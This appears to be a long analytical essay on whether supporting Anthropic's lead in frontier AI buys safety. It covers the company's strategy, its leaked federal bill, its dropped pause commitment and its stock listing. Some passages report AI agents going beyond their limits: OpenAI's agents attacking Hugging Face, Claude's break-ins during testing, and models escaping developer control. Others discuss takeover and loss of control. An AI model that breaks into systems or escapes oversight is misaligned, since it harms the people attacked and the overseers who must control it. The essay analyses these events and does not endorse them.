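The political argument is that a company at the frontier gets a say in what governments do. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's account from 2025, lists this first in its summary of the company's strategy, saying that Anthropic stays at the frontier so that it reliably has "a seat at the table". It also says the company believes that making superintelligence safe is probably not very hard and that totalitarian governments are reasonably likely to misuse it. In September 2026 Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a middle way. He argued that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be reckless.

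Amodei calls Anthropic's influence on its rivals the "race to the top." Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can use, adopts practices that attract researchers, and shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. In his November essay, Amodei describes how recruitment puts pressure on other companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

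After the White House accord, Sarah Heck wrote that "you can't do safety from second place", which sounds much more like the race Amodei denies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, put the remark on a list of nine recent actions that he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. The list also included an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, the use of Claude to speed up AI research, weaker safety commitments and a draft federal bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the list and Amodei's reply.

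Amodei replied that many of these actions followed from a strategy Anthropic had held for years. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...". He considered the chip team, the computing deals and the AI research ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and he defended the changed commitments as necessary flexibility. But he accepted that Anthropic could have better handled the draft bill, a letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins during testing, and Heck's remark. He thought the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety that year far outweighed Calvin's list.

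Several companies are at the frontier at any time, so Amodei's reply supports staying close to the best model more than it supports beating OpenAI. In November he added that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, and that a leader also speeds up the whole field. thezvi emphasizes this, since a company that can race to the top from second place has less need to race for first. Such a company could match its rivals' models a few months later instead of pushing past them.

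### Whether the developers differ

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an expert panel's safety grades for seven AI developers. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. xAI and Meta received Ds, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek received Fs. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from superhuman AI. The institute campaigns against building such systems, which may explain the low grades but wouldn't obviously change the ranking. The grades are also dated, because the companies have changed many of their practices since.

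More recent evidence suggests that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than the gap between those two and the weakest developers. Zvi Mowshowitz has learned a lot from the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI, and occasionally Google, which often contain facts that embarrass the company. He doubts that a law requiring such reports could stop xAI or Meta from publishing one that revealed little, though he thinks the other three could do the same if they chose to. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk assessment but agreed that the risk was low. METR's review is a useful outside check on Anthropic, but it doesn't show how Anthropic compares with other developers.

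The safety incidents of 2026 also favor Anthropic, but only slightly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei admits that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. One severe incident is a small sample, and a company that watches its models closely will find more to report. Anthropic, which people trust for its candor, should have been slower to offer the most comforting explanation for Claude's break-ins. Its letter to Congress said that a misconfigured test, rather than misaligned goals, best explained them, and the company later walked the letter back.

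Anthropic asks for stronger rules than most of its rivals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* found Amodei's November proposals more detailed, with more explicit limits, than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. A larger share of Anthropic's staff also signed the employee letter on pacing. These are signs of concern, which is easier to observe than competence. Comparisons of the models can change with each release. In November Zvi reported that OpenAI's Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, and that Claude Fable 5.2 seemed "underbaked" in places and relatively vulnerable to some kinds of error. Neither finding shows which company would be more likely to keep control of a much stronger model.

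The benefit of keeping the most careful developer ahead depends on how hard it is to keep control of superintelligence. If it is easy, a careful developer might fail 1 percent of the time and a careless one 2 percent, so choosing the careful one removes one percentage point of risk. If it is close to hopeless, they might fail 95 and 98 percent of the time, a difference of three points. If it is hard but manageable, they might fail 10 and 30 percent of the time, a difference of twenty. These invented numbers illustrate why people who broadly agree about Anthropic's character can disagree about whether to help it. Mowshowitz thinks well of the company's chances if the main need is competent people who care about safety, but writes that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that.

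Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, but thezvi finds no explanation in his essay of why he believes this. Hubinger, who works for him at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. If most of that danger would remain even with Anthropic in the lead, preferring Anthropic to OpenAI is reasonable but leaves most of the problem unsolved.

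People at Anthropic may also overestimate how much more careful they are than their rivals. Molly White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a passage arguing that the company sincerely believes nobody else is worried enough, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". Even someone who sincerely believes that every rival is worse can use that belief to justify almost anything that keeps them ahead.

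### Which achievements needed a leader

Anthropic was behind when it introduced the best-known practice that rivals copied. In September 2023 it published its first responsible scaling policy, which included a conditional promise to pause. The company was then worth about $4 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, from 2024, describes it as having been the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the companies building frontier AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies anyway. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later wrote the idea of a safety framework into law.

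A small company near the frontier was therefore enough to set an example. Governments could spread the practice too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea secured promises from 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, to publish such frameworks. The example may have made those promises easier to secure, since officials could point to an existing policy.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches concedes that the timing doesn't prove the company's growth caused the change, and finds Kaplan's reasoning sound. If it is, the case for backing Anthropic is weaker, because a leader under the same pressure might abandon other commitments when its supporters most need it to keep them. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic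 with announcing the change openly, but thinks it broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in the future.

The promise to admit embedded evaluators is better evidence for the value of leading. Anthropic was at or near the front when it made the promise, and Altman quickly matched it, though OpenAI had reasons of its own, having just investigated the Hugging Face attack. A law could also have required evaluators at companies that would never volunteer, but no law did. Two leading companies now have outside evaluators working inside them, although neither has given the evaluators everything it promised.

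Amodei puts Anthropic's support for SB 53 first on his list of costly choices. He says that AI regulation was very unpopular at the time and that the company argued for a stronger bill than the one California passed. A frontier company's support is valuable because it undercuts the claim that no developer could operate under the law. But OpenAI could have provided that support too. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #168* that OpenAI endorsed a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, in May 2026. The bills themselves came from legislators such as Scott Wiener, not from AI developers.

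Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the clearest case in which the leader had to be careful, because only the leader had the model to withhold. If a less careful company had been first to build a model with the same hacking abilities, it might have sold it at once. A regulator with the power to review models could have ordered the delay instead, but the United States had no such regulator. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with those who suspect the warning was marketing, since Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release and two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. That sequence fits a sincere warning equally well, because a company worried about misuse would spend the delay building guardrails.

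Anthropic's earlier delay of its first Claude model supports Amodei's view that followers have less influence. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the model. Amodei held it back for more testing, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. Amodei told TIME he suspected he had done the right thing but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

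Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, also depended on the government wanting its model. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #157* that by late February 2026 the Pentagon was close to using one of two extreme measures against the company. The refusal took courage and hurt the company, but its effect on safety is hard to judge, because the military could turn to other suppliers and only Congress could set limits for all of them. It also addressed government misuse of AI more than loss of control.

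Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot in Amodei's examples, but thinks other considerations forced it to act as it did in several of them. Anthropic may also do harm that offsets these examples. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a debate in which Liron Shapira argued that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI, because even the worried company is doing it. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but agreed that it would be better if nobody was moving toward superintelligence. Nobody has measured the effect Shapira describes, but it would presumably grow with the company's reputation, so the most trusted developer would do the most to make the race seem respectable.

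### The bill Anthropic wrote

Being a leading company should help a developer most in influencing Congress. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, giving outsiders a rare look at how the company used that influence.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines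 its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would not defer to the department's judgment. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.

The obvious comparison is with the FRONTIER Act, which is already before the House. The table draws on Hashim's article and on comments by Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

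| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a government license |
| Power to write detailed rules later | Almost none | Very strong |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce must win a court order | Government has emergency shutdown authority |
| State frontier AI laws | Overrides many, and seems to stop states suspending models | Overrides many |
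| Evaluators' work | Continuing, with better access to information | Weaker provisions |
| Escapes and automated AI research | Specific provisions | Weaker provisions |

Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than it is under existing law. Bullock called it a fairly reasonable safety bill, but he expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering developers the easiest and cheapest audits. The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's own June framework, which said Congress should not override state laws without a rigorous federal regime, and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's safety law, held Anthropic to that framework.

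The Hugging Face attack fell below the draft's thresholds. It killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so Commerce could have blocked OpenAI's models only by persuading a judge that something far worse was imminent. The draft would have required OpenAI to report the escape, and it would have let a court halt a model's internal use as well as its release. Even the draft's critics welcomed the extension to internal use as an improvement.

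Anthropic had an understandable reason to want the courts involved. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* recounts that export restrictions forced the company to halt access to two models from 12 June until 1 July. Bullock pointed out that a president who disliked a company could abuse an emergency power to shut down its models. But a judge can review a shutdown after it starts, and a dangerous model could do irreparable harm while a case was being argued. Mowshowitz would therefore shut the model down first and litigate afterwards.

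Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it to leave states a role in matters such as a developer's ability to shut down a model. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model mustn't be so high that nobody uses the power, and that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which Anthropic had copied from California law. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, gives Cimino's statement at length and thinks it missed the central objection, which was that Anthropic had offered a compromise weaker than a bill from the summer when Congress was becoming willing to accept more.

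By the end of November, Amodei was asking for most of what the critics wanted, including a federal law that would mainly set a minimum standard for states to exceed. The company deserves credit for responding to criticism. But the critics who changed its position, such as Calvin and Bores, had no frontier model. They had read the bill carefully and were willing to embarrass the people who wrote it.

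OpenAI also has access to policymakers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. So a developer doesn't need to lead the race to be heard in Washington, and a company that is heard there doesn't always ask for what its supporters expect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf would rather take power over the pace of AI away from the companies than choose the right company to hold it.

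### Jobs, shares, lobbying and praise

Taking a job is the most direct way to back a developer. A new engineer helps the company lead only if they are better than the person it would otherwise have hired, and Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates. A few exceptional researchers could matter much more. But if they worked on making models more capable, they would help the company lead by speeding up the technology they fear. In October, according to a headline linked in Hashim's article, Yoshua Bengio advised people who prioritize safety to leave frontier companies.

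Safety researchers mainly change how careful a company is, and they may do more good at a company other than the most careful one. Suppose a hundred of them could lower the risk from a rival's models by 2 percentage points, and the rival has a 50 percent chance of leading. Joining the rival would then lower overall risk by 1 point. If joining the most careful company instead raised its chance of leading by 5 points, and its models were 10 points less risky than the rival's, overall risk would fall by half a point. Other guesses would reverse the result, especially if the rival ignored its safety staff. Which company a safety-minded researcher should join therefore depends on this comparison.

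Buying shares does very little to keep a developer ahead. Anthropic listed at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), so $10,000 buys one 150-millionth of the company. Someone who buys from another shareholder gives the company no money. Private investors supplied money before the listing, but even $1 million would have been one part in 65,000 of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May. An investment may affect the investor more than the company, because the investor has to judge whether the company deserves to lead and now profits if it does.

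Lobbying could change more, because a government can hold back a company overnight, as Anthropic found in June. But most safety laws would bind every developer, so they would improve the industry without putting Anthropic ahead. Export controls hold back Chinese companies but do little to change the ranking of American ones. Public First, which Anthropic helps fund, backed candidates for their views on regulation, which is different from helping one company win. Lobbying for Anthropic in particular would mean seeking favors for it or protecting it from the government. Such protection can weaken the government powers that a pause would require, as the leaked draft would have done.

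Praise is easy to give, and it can reach the recruits and customers whose preferences drive the race to the top. It is most useful when it concerns a particular practice. A researcher who publicly praises embedded evaluators gives Google a reason to admit them, and can withdraw the praise if the evaluators turn out to have little access. But praising Anthropic as the responsible company gives it a reputation it can keep even if it drops the practices that earned it.

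## Whether a lead buys safety, and what pursuing it costs

Keeping the most careful developer ahead makes people safer only if that developer uses its lead. Supporters of the strategy expect it to stop making its models more capable once they come close to being dangerous, and to work on safety while its rivals catch up. A company two months ahead can stop for about two months before a rival reaches the same point.

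Backing a developer to use its lead for safety work succeeds only if five things go right. The company must have a lead, the lead must be long enough, the company must recognize when to stop, it must actually stop, and the safety work must succeed in the time available. If each step has an 80 percent chance of going right, assuming the earlier ones did, the whole plan has about a 33 percent chance. At 90 percent each, the chance is about 59 percent. People who back a developer with work or money mostly affect whether it has a lead and how long the lead is.

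### How long a lead lasts

Leads at the frontier are short. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and David Bellamy puts his institute in the Emirates about six months behind the leaders. Both men have a stake in these estimates. Outsiders can compare only released models, and a rival may have a better one that it hasn't released.

Faster progress can shorten a company's lead in time even if the gap between its models and a follower's stays the same. If the follower needs four months to close the gap and AI assistance then doubles its speed, it needs only two. If only the leader speeds up, the lead grows. Theft of the leader's best model could end the lead in a day, and Rob Wiblin suspects China of theft already.

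In *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a critic writes that racing to automate AI research makes little sense unless Anthropic expects to get ahead of more reckless or more totalitarian developers, and doubts that it can.

Mythos is the closest thing to a real example of a developer giving up some of its lead for safety. By Amodei's account, Anthropic lost much of its lead by withholding Mythos, and Fable, the version it later released, had guardrails. Delay was a suitable response because engineers know how to build filters that block many requests for help with hacking. They have no comparable method for making a superintelligence safe, so a delay of the same length might achieve much less.

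### Getting ahead by speeding everyone up

A company usually gets ahead by improving its models faster, which can expose everyone to the danger sooner. Suppose two developers would each be able to build a dangerous system in 24 months. One invests heavily in speed and gets there in 20. Its rival learns from its releases, works harder to keep up and gets there in 22.

| | Neither pushes ahead | One pushes ahead |
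|---|---|---|
| Leader can build a dangerous system | Month 24 | Month 20 |
| Rival can build one | Month 24 | Month 22 |
| Lead | None | 2 months |
| Time for safety work if the leader spends its whole lead | 24 months | 22 months |

The company has gained a two-month lead by bringing dangerous capability four months closer. Even if it uses the whole lead for safety work, everyone has two months less time than before.

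The trade can still be worthwhile if a month of stopping yields much more safety work than an ordinary month. Suppose an ordinary month yields one unit and a month of stopping yields *k* units. Pushing ahead then gives 20 + 2*k* units, against 24 otherwise, so it is better when *k* is above 2. A company with a fifth of its researchers on safety could in theory raise *k* to 5 by moving all the others to safety. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* points out that, in practice, it is awkward to find safe work for people who have spent years making models more capable. Anthropic had at least begun to do this by November.

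Legislators, inspectors and diplomats would gain nothing from that extra effort. They would have two months less however hard the company's researchers worked.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up the frontier. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) says he thinks the effect is significant. He led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left about three months before publishing the letter in late November. He believes the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, giving Chinese developers better models to distill, and pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. This is an insider's judgement, and OpenAI might have done much the same without Anthropic.

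### What happened to the promise to stop

Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz writes that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has already released one.

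In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes safety roadmaps, with goals it grades itself on, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which helps choose the board) can each veto a large advance in capability. But the company can rewrite the policy whenever it likes, and Mowshowitz calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

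Anthropic's main reason for the change was that stopping alone while others raced would not make the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In reviewing the old policy, Anthropic found that it had led to stronger safeguards but not to agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. Governments had been slow to act.

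This lack of agreement matters because the whole plan depends on the leader recognizing when to stop. If Anthropic's staff and outside experts couldn't agree in 2025 on how dangerous a model was, a leader close to superintelligence will probably face the same doubt with rivals a few months behind. The critic in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* predicts a period when a training run might be dangerous but isn't clearly so, while a totalitarian rival is still working on one of its own. The company could then find a respectable reason to continue for another month, and then another.

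Mowshowitz asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic won't. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from a stricter list of what it thinks every company should have to do. Mowshowitz cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow the stricter list even while it leads, the experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

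For people who want Anthropic to use its lead to stop, it makes some sense to require this only when the lead is significant, since a company without a lead has none to use. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and because leads at the frontier last a few months, it may never decide that it has one. The condition also gives the company another reason to race, because it has to get further ahead before it needs to stop.

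Anthropic has since gone further than its policy, delaying pretraining by at least six weeks although it had not promised to. A company can evidently slow down without a binding commitment, but its supporters then have to trust it to do so each time.

### Whether it matters who wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the plan fails at its last step, whoever carries it out. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, they argue that modern techniques don't produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Solving such a problem normally takes a lot of trial and error, and they think the first serious error with a superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare AI researchers unfavorably with the operators of Chernobyl, who had safety manuals and a reactor that physicists understood. They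 also argue that an AI doesn't absorb its preferences from "whoever’s standing closest", so a superintelligence built by kind people would be just as deadly as one built by cruel people.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Without a plan, Anthropic can't know how long a lead it needs. Hubinger also wrote that the company was trying its best and that he thought the risk from present models was low.

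Others think alignment is hard but that a careful team could achieve it. They can point out that developers already correct many faults in their models, and that researchers can practise on each generation before the stakes rise. In Amodei's version of this view, which thezvi calls the operational excellence theory of alignment, competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that they will do the same for much more capable ones.

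Critics and Anthropic's staff can disagree less than it sounds. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* criticizes the company, and its author gave a 15 percent chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that much depended on this number but put it at about 5 percent. The critic admitted that at 5 percent it would be hard to say whether extinction or catastrophic misuse was the greater worry.

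Neither number is the chance that a short lead will be enough. A two-month lead is too short whether the problem takes three years to solve or ten. To defend the plan, Hatfield-Dodds would have to think it fairly likely that a few extra months will be enough, which is a much stronger claim than that ten years probably won't be necessary.

Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they write that it doesn't matter who wins. Even if a developer's good intentions don't affect its AI's goals, they can affect whether it builds the AI. A company that examined its model, concluded that nobody could control the next one and refused to continue would do some good. But unless its rivals stopped too, it would delay the arrival of such a model only by the length of its lead. If alignment is not yet possible, a careful leader is useful mainly because it might persuade everyone else to stop.

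### After the win

Suppose the careful company builds a superintelligence it can control. Its rivals are a few months behind and may be less careful. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks people who want the United States to beat China what they would do in the year or two before China caught up.

The options Gwern considers for the winner are unattractive. It could sabotage its rival's projects through hacking on a huge scale. It could lobby the United Nations to ban rival systems and enforce the ban with air strikes. It could buy its rival off with a share of the technology, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid growth. Gwern doesn't accept that the AI will think of something, because any workable plan it found might be one the winner had already refused to carry out. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not use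 them to stop the Soviet program, and an arms race followed.

Even a large lead may not let a country impose its will. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, distinguishes such a lead from a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. The United States was much more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz counts all three wars as failures. If AI gave the United States an advantage that wasn't decisive, the result could be a long standoff like the Cold War, with more destructive weapons on both sides.

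According to Mateusz, most people who recommend racing say little about what should follow. Amodei has been more specific. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain clear military superiority through AI and then share the benefits with countries that support it. That answers Gwern's question, but it assumes that China would wait while the coalition pulled ahead, when China might instead race harder or attack first. A company could not carry out the plan itself, so the people who helped Anthropic win would also have to trust the American government of the day.

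The least coercive outcome of a race is for the winner to negotiate limits on everyone else's AI. Those limits would need inspectors, penalties and a reason for China to agree, the same things that people who call a pause impossible say are missing. The winner would have more to offer by then, and its AI might help design the inspections. Even so, anyone who rejects a pause as unenforceable needs to explain why limits could be enforced after the race.

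### What the belief does to everyone else

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that its staff are unusually altruistic, and he thinks this is part of the problem. Someone convinced that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so any precaution that might make it lose the lead begins to look harmful. In his account, this changed the company's strategy. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable.

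The same belief gives Anthropic's staff a motive to think badly of OpenAI, because if Altman is as worried as they are, they have less excuse for racing him. Zarkesh was deeply unsettled by the idea that his own work might have done harm, and says he didn't see how much he had been rationalizing until he left. He also says Anthropic's hawkish attitude to competitors and China has held back cooperation.

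Others describe the belief in similar terms. Jacob Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. According to TheWrap, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team there and has not resigned, has said publicly that developers continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies. The belief is probably common. Showing that it distorts anyone's judgement is harder, because a belief can be both convenient and true.

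OpenAI's release of its pretraining losses on 22 November was a small test. Zarkesh called it "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He worried that Anthropic would find reasonable arguments against almost any shared limit and might not be able to tell them apart from its commercial interests. Jared Kaplan did object to a limit based on loss, but he reciprocated within two weeks by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. His objections were good, though nobody outside the company can know whether he would have pressed them as hard against a limit that favored Anthropic. Zarkesh notes that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it.

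He wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly instead of through essays and posts, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

Any developer can think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began partly because their founders feared what would happen if someone else built advanced AI first, and Amodei left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and its approach to safety, as Mint recounts. If three companies each decide they must lead and speed up their work by four months, none of them gains a lead and everyone has four months less to prepare. At most one of the three can be right that it is the most careful, so outsiders should give little weight to a company's own opinion of how careful it is.

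### When a follower stops

A careful company that is behind can make the leader safer by stopping development. The leader then has less reason to hurry and can spend longer on safety without losing its lead.

Suppose a follower has a 10 percent chance of overtaking the leader. If both race, whoever wins has a 30 percent chance of losing control of its system. If the follower stops and the leader slows down in response, the risk falls to 20 percent. The follower values its own safe win at 1, the leader's safe win at *v*, and loss of control at 0. Racing is worth 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 × *v*, or 0.07 + 0.63*v*, to the follower. Stopping is worth 0.8*v*, so the follower does better by stopping if *v* is above about 0.41.

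The follower should therefore stop unless it thinks a safe win by its rival would be less than about two fifths as good as its own. A company that distrusts its rival so much that it considers the rival's win almost as bad as extinction will keep racing and make extinction more likely. If the follower's chance of winning were 50 percent, *v* would have to be above about 0.78 for stopping to make sense, so the argument for stopping is much stronger for a company far behind than for Anthropic or OpenAI, each of which can reasonably hope to win.

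The leader also has to notice that the follower has stopped, believe it won't restart soon, and use the time for safety instead of extending its lead. Embedded evaluators could help with the first two. If there are several followers, they may all have to stop before the leader feels able to slow down.

A company in second place has some influence over how much the leader hurries, and it can use that influence without taking the lead. Sarah Heck overlooked this when she said that nobody can do safety from second place.

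### Power in one company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its warnings that people could lose control of such systems or that a few people could use them to gain power. They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

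More than 1,000 people have signed, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, Soares, and the pause campaigners Holly Elmore and Connor Leahy. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants people to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Elmore and Verdon can agree about Anthropic without agreeing on what to do about AI, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for a pause.

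The charge about self-improvement has good support in Anthropic's own filing for the listing. According to Mint, Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, which could give the company a competitive advantage. Investors were buying into the same process that Anthropic had warned might escape human control, although a prospectus does have to explain how a company expects to make money.

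Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which it announced in advance and explained. The word better fits a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Nathan Calvin includes in his list of complaints and says has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei replies by citing the company's support for California's SB 53. The leaked federal draft is stronger evidence for the critics. Anthony Cimino says that since 2024 the company has wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it sets a very strong federal standard, and Mowshowitz replies that the draft did not set one.

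The listing may have made the people who would have to stop the work both more biased and more independent. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) gives an estimate that nearly 600 employees made more than $100 million each from their stock options. Someone whose fortune depends on the share price has a reason to keep Anthropic in front, but a researcher with $100 million can also afford to resign, or to vote against a training run and lose the job.

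Some of the money will go to the people who are supposed to criticize the company. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the Center for AI Safety says the company's leadership is already "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety groups. That is a strong claim from an opponent, but even a much smaller share would make an organization hesitate to criticize a likely donor. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes another critic's advice that staff and applicants treat Anthropic more like a normal company, because its special governance arrangements probably won't hold under real pressure. Public shareholders are a new source of pressure, though the disclosure rules that come with them also let outsiders see more of what the company does.

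Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The danger doesn't require bad motives. A lead of a few weeks would give Anthropic little power and little time for safety work. A lead long enough to solve alignment might also let it dominate its rivals and even governments, if its AI were as capable as its founders expect. The longer the lead, the more a supporter has to trust whoever runs the company by then. Mateusz warns that such power could corrupt the people who hold it and erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

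On 25 November Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. An old product slide had described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei replied the same day that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He said the report had confused handing over government with letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. According to Mowshowitz, he has also pointed to costly choices such as refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. These sacrifices are real and his position on self-government is clear, but a later chief executive could decide differently.

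At the opening bell, Amodei said that avoiding catastrophe "depends on the choices made by the people building AI". His critics would agree that it depends on those choices, but would object that nobody else gets to make them.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that if it shrank, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta would carry on, and fewer of the people at the front would have thought hard about losing control of AI. Scott Alexander argues that if a global pause fails, much depends on whether the leading companies take alignment seriously. The signatories ask people to reject Anthropic's bid for power but don't ask its rivals to stop. An investor who moved money from Anthropic to Meta in response to the statement would probably make matters worse. But if Zarkesh is right about the pressure Anthropic puts on the others, weakening it might also slow the race.

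Measures that bind every frontier company avoid that trade-off, because they slow Anthropic without letting another developer take its place. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sought something close to this on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together to end what they call the companies' "unlawful path to disaster".
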